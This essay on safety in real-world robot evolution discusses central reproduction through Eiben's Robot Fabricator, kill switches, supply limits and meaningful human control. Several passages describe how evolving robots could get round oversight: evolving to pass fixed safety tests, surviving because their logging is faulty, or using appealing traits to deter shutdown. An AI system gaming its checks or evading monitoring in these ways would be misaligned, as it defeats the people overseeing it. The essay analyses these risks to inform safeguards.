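In 2014, Eiben rejected robot reproduction through eggs or "pregnancy" on principle and demanded a "shutdown guarantee" for every physical system that evolves. By 2021, he had made the Robot Fabricator a defining part of the EvoSphere and opposed all distributed reproduction, in which the robots themselves reproduce, wherever they are. His objection covered robots that assemble themselves from autonomous modules, as the SYMBRION robots did.

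Requiring central reproduction may be stricter than necessary for modular robots. Self-sacrifice doesn't increase the population, because one parent disappears for each child. Eggs can't produce more bodies than the stock of modules allows, and somebody still has to manufacture the modules. But neither method has a single place where people can stop reproduction.

### What the rule limits

A made-up example shows how much a central factory can limit population growth. Suppose a population starts with 20 robots and one Fabricator makes two more a day. After 30 days there are at most 20 + (2 × 30) = 80 robots. Now suppose the robots can build each other and the population doubles every three days. After 30 days it has doubled ten times, to 20 × 2¹⁰ = 20,480. After another 30 days, the Fabricator's population is at most 140, while the population of robots that build each other would be about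 21 million if it had not run out of materials.

The Fabricator's limit works even without human supervision, unless a Fabricator can build another Fabricator. In that case, the number of Fabricators could double too.

Slow growth is also the main drawback of the rule. *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) discusses a machine that would copy itself on the Moon, using mostly local materials, to build infrastructure cheaply. If each machine made two others per generation, there would be about two million after 13 generations. A central factory would prevent this growth, so the paper concludes that it isn't practical for this purpose and sets the rule aside. Two years later, Eiben nevertheless wrote that real-world robot evolution should always follow the rule.

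The two positions are easier to reconcile in a table adapted from the 2019 paper:

| | Central production | Distributed production |
|---|---|---|
| **Identical copies** | Ordinary factory | Self-copying machines that do not evolve |
| **Copies with variation** | EvoSphere | Self-copying machines that evolve |

An EvoSphere and the Moon machine are both designed to avoid machines that copy themselves and also evolve. The EvoSphere gives up distributed production, while the Moon machine gives up variation as far as possible. The Moon machine's genetic code would contain extra bits that let it detect and correct copying errors, and its neural networks would be fixed so that it couldn't learn. A counter could also limit the number of generations. Ellery and Eiben admit that some errors might still get through eventually, in which case these measures would only slow evolution.

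### After the factory closes

An EvoSphere's kill switch stops reproduction, but Ellery and Eiben note that all existing robots may continue to operate, so the name is misleading. In 2012, Eiben and colleagues had also proposed a "freeze switch", which would stop evolution once the robots had the desired properties, without killing the system. Closing the Fabricator is closer to that than to the complete shutdown they wanted for emergencies.

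The remaining robots would disappear only as they broke down. If 80 robots failed at random after an average of 30 days, about 29 would still be running a month after the factory closed, and about four after three months. Robots that could repair themselves would last longer, and in 2013 Eiben and colleagues considered self-repair essential for robots in the real world.

Adult robots can also keep learning, so their behaviour may change after the last birth. Their software might keep evolving too, as it did in the puck-collecting simulation by Haasdijk and colleagues. If robots in an EvoSphere could also pass controllers to each other, closing the Fabricator would stop the evolution of bodies but not of controllers. Eiben's claim that the switch stops evolution therefore also needs a rule that robots may send genotypes to the factory but not install each other's.

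Nitschke and Eiben, in *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution*, describe a design that would leave fewer robots at large. AutoFac, a proposed automatic robot factory, would score each generation, then take all of it out of service and recycle the parts for the next, so only one generation would be active at a time. However, the robots would have to come back for recycling, and a robot that had gone wrong might be the least likely to return.

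### Dangers other than numbers

The most detailed discussion of these dangers is by Eiben, Ellers, Meynen and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution: Ethical Concerns*. They distinguish three risks:

- Multiplication is growth that uses up space, energy or raw materials. They compare it to a plague of locusts, in which no single insect is dangerous.
- Maladaptation is the evolution of harmful ways to do a useful task. Robots that need materials might take houses apart for the stones or cut up car tyres for the rubber.
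- Domination would occur if robots became better than people at understanding situations and began to arrange people's lives, as parents do for children. People might come to no physical harm but would lose some of their autonomy.

Eiben, Ellers and colleagues think robots with only animal-level intelligence could cause serious harm, especially if many of them cooperated as ants and wasps do.

Central reproduction is a good safeguard against uncontrolled multiplication. It also helps against maladaptation by giving people a place to test new robots and time to notice a bad trend, though a single robot can still damage a house. It seems weakest against domination, because people who came to depend on the robots' decisions would have little wish to stop producing them.

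Fumiya Iida, one of the builders of the mother robot, is less worried. In *How we built a robot that can evolve*, he agrees that such systems need careful monitoring but argues that these robots "will always be, within our expected boundaries and control", because engineers build technology piece by piece and understand how each piece works. His argument is convincing for the mother robot, whose children had at most five cubes and depended on an external computer.

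Iida's claim is less convincing for an EvoSphere. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues call robot evolution "second order engineering" because people design a system that then designs the robots. Engineers can understand every part of the factory without knowing what its hundredth generation of robots will do. Iida values the mother robot for producing designs that engineers would be unlikely to consider, and he sees no reason why future child robots couldn't become mothers themselves. When he says "always", he is making a prediction about machines much more capable than the ones he built.

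### Other safeguards, and how evolution might defeat them

Eiben, Ellers and colleagues would supplement the factory with two measures from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on superintelligent AI. The first is to use simulations to predict where the population is heading. They concede that current methods can't predict real-world robot evolution, but point out that weather and epidemic models are useful without getting every detail right. The second is value loading, which means giving robots goals that are safe for people. For example, designers could make robots with no drive to reproduce outside the centre.

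Such goals are reliable only if they survive reproduction, and a goal stored in the genotype can mutate like any other part of it. The four authors therefore want to combine values that evolution can't change with features that it can, and to check every newborn robot before it leaves the facility. They say this would require new technology.

They also consider how a population might escape control. They think the most obvious way, robots starting to reproduce outside the central facility, is very unlikely. Modular robots built replicas of themselves as early as 2005, but the copies were identical, so they could not evolve. It is also hard to see how selection would produce this ability gradually, since a robot with half of the equipment needed to build another robot would gain no offspring from it.

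As a precaution, people could control an ingredient that every new robot needs. Ellery and Eiben described such a scheme for the Moon, where sodium and chlorine are scarce. Their machines would depend on salt from Earth to process the materials for motor magnets, glass and silicone. They would also need tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, mined from asteroid material at special sites on the Moon. Cutting off either supply would stop replication. However, central supply points would become traffic bottlenecks as the population grew.

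Eiben, Ellers and colleagues think a more realistic risk is that robots would stop sharing data about what they do. This could happen without any intent to deceive. If supervisors removed robots whose logs recorded dangerous behaviour, dangerous robots with faulty logging would survive more often and leave more offspring. The researchers propose a compulsory data recorder in every robot, like an aircraft's flight recorder, but call this a partial solution. A flight recorder mostly helps investigators after a crash. To prevent harm, somebody would have to read the data while the robot was still active, and the Fabricator should refuse genotypes from robots whose recorders had stopped working.

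Third, people could become fond of the robots. Big eyes, appealing sounds or certain ways of moving could lead a person to give a robot extra energy or let it reproduce, and these features would then spread. They could also make people reluctant to use the kill switch. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues offer no specific remedy. One precaution would be to set the conditions for a shutdown in advance and leave the decision to people who don't work with the robots.

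Central reproduction may make this problem worse. If robots can have offspring only through the Fabricator, any inherited trait that gets a robot's genotype accepted more often will spread. The trait might be skill at the robot's work, but it could also be a trick for passing the final test or an appearance that the operators like.

Screening has the same difficulty. The software that rejects unbuildable genotypes could also check for a dangerous tool or an oversized body, but it could not predict everything a robot would later learn to do. Tests on newborn robots would catch more, but if the test stayed the same for many generations, the population could evolve to pass it without becoming safe, much as simulated robots come to rely on errors in a simulator. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues expect something like an arms race, in which people have to keep changing their controls.

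### Who is responsible, and could a shutdown be wrong?

If an evolved robot injures someone, it may be hard to decide who is to blame. Engineers designed the genetic code and the rules for mutation, but nobody chose that robot's body or controller. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues discuss this as a "responsibility gap", a serious risk with no obvious person to hold responsible.

To close it, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues turn to an account of human control by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. On this account, a system is under meaningful human control if it behaves in line with human interests and its behaviour can be traced to at least one person who understands how it works and why it matters morally. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues think their safeguards do much to show whether the robots serve human interests. They admit that nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to meet the second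 condition, though complete records of every robot's ancestry would help.

A central factory at least makes it easier to identify who is responsible for each robot, because its operator could be required to approve every genotype before construction. If robots instead reproduced by scattering eggs across a forest, nobody would have approved the offspring.

In the same paper, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues also ask whether people might have duties to the robots. They suggest that people might come to see the robots as a form of life because the robots reproduce, which the authors call the crucial difference between life and non-life in biology, and because they are products of evolution rather than just human design. People might then feel that the population deserves protection, and wonder whether using the kill switch is more like turning off a machine or killing a living being. The authors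 leave the question open.

Reproduction and evolution seem like weak grounds for such a duty. Bacteria do both, and people kill them without qualms, while a mule deserves kind treatment even though it is usually sterile. Most people care more about whether an animal can suffer, and neither argument depends on whether the robots can. The switch closes the Fabricator without destroying any robots, so the objection must be to ending a species rather than to killing its members. Deactivating the robots that are still running would raise the question of a duty to individual robots.

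### When the robots are far away

Emma Hart, a professor at Edinburgh Napier University and a member of the ARE team, warns in remarks quoted by ZME Science that evolved robots could cause damage or hurt people. She suggests limiting the materials for new robots and monitoring existing ones to predict problems. But she says the "most obvious and effective solution" is central reproduction with a human overseer who has a kill switch.

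The project's long-term aim makes the overseer's job harder. In a 2021 essay for The Conversation, *We're teaching robots to evolve autonomously*, Hart looks forward to ecosystems of robots that live and work for long periods "without the need for direct human oversight". Eiben uses almost the same words for his imagined colony on another planet. An overseer could still control the factory while the robots worked unsupervised, but if the factory were on Mars, the overseer would probably have to control it from Earth.

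The delay is a minor problem. A radio signal takes at most about 22 minutes to reach Mars, and a Fabricator that needs 12 hours per robot could finish at most one in that time. Even if the Sun interrupted contact for two weeks, as it does about every two years, the Fabricator would make only 28 robots. A more serious problem is that nobody would be there to cut the power if the factory didn't receive the command or carry it out. People on Earth would also depend on data from the colony to find out that something was wrong.

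Production would be safer if it stopped unless people acted to continue it. Alan Winfield's plan for ARE has this property. In Digital Trends' *Evolving, self-replicating robots are here* (2021), he proposes landing several robot factories on a planet, along with a limited supply of motors, sensors and electronics. The population can't grow out of control because the parts run out, and the factories eventually fail too. If a factory arrived with 500 motors and each robot needed five, for instance, there could never be more than 100 robots at once, and the number would fall as motors wore out.

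This protection lasts only while the robots need parts that they can't make. If the printers in Eiben's colony could make motors and processors from local materials, the supply would no longer run out. Ellery and Eiben note that relying on salt from Earth as a control wouldn't work on Mars, presumably because Mars has its own salts. Controlling the supply of processors might work better, since they are among the hardest parts to manufacture.

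But a colony that needed processors from Earth would be less independent than the one Eiben wants. Nitschke and Eiben repeat the rule about central reproduction, but they also hope for "self-sustaining" robot colonies and for factories that people can drop into any remote and hostile environment. As a colony makes more for itself, people have fewer supplies to cut off and must rely more on being able to stop a distant factory by command.
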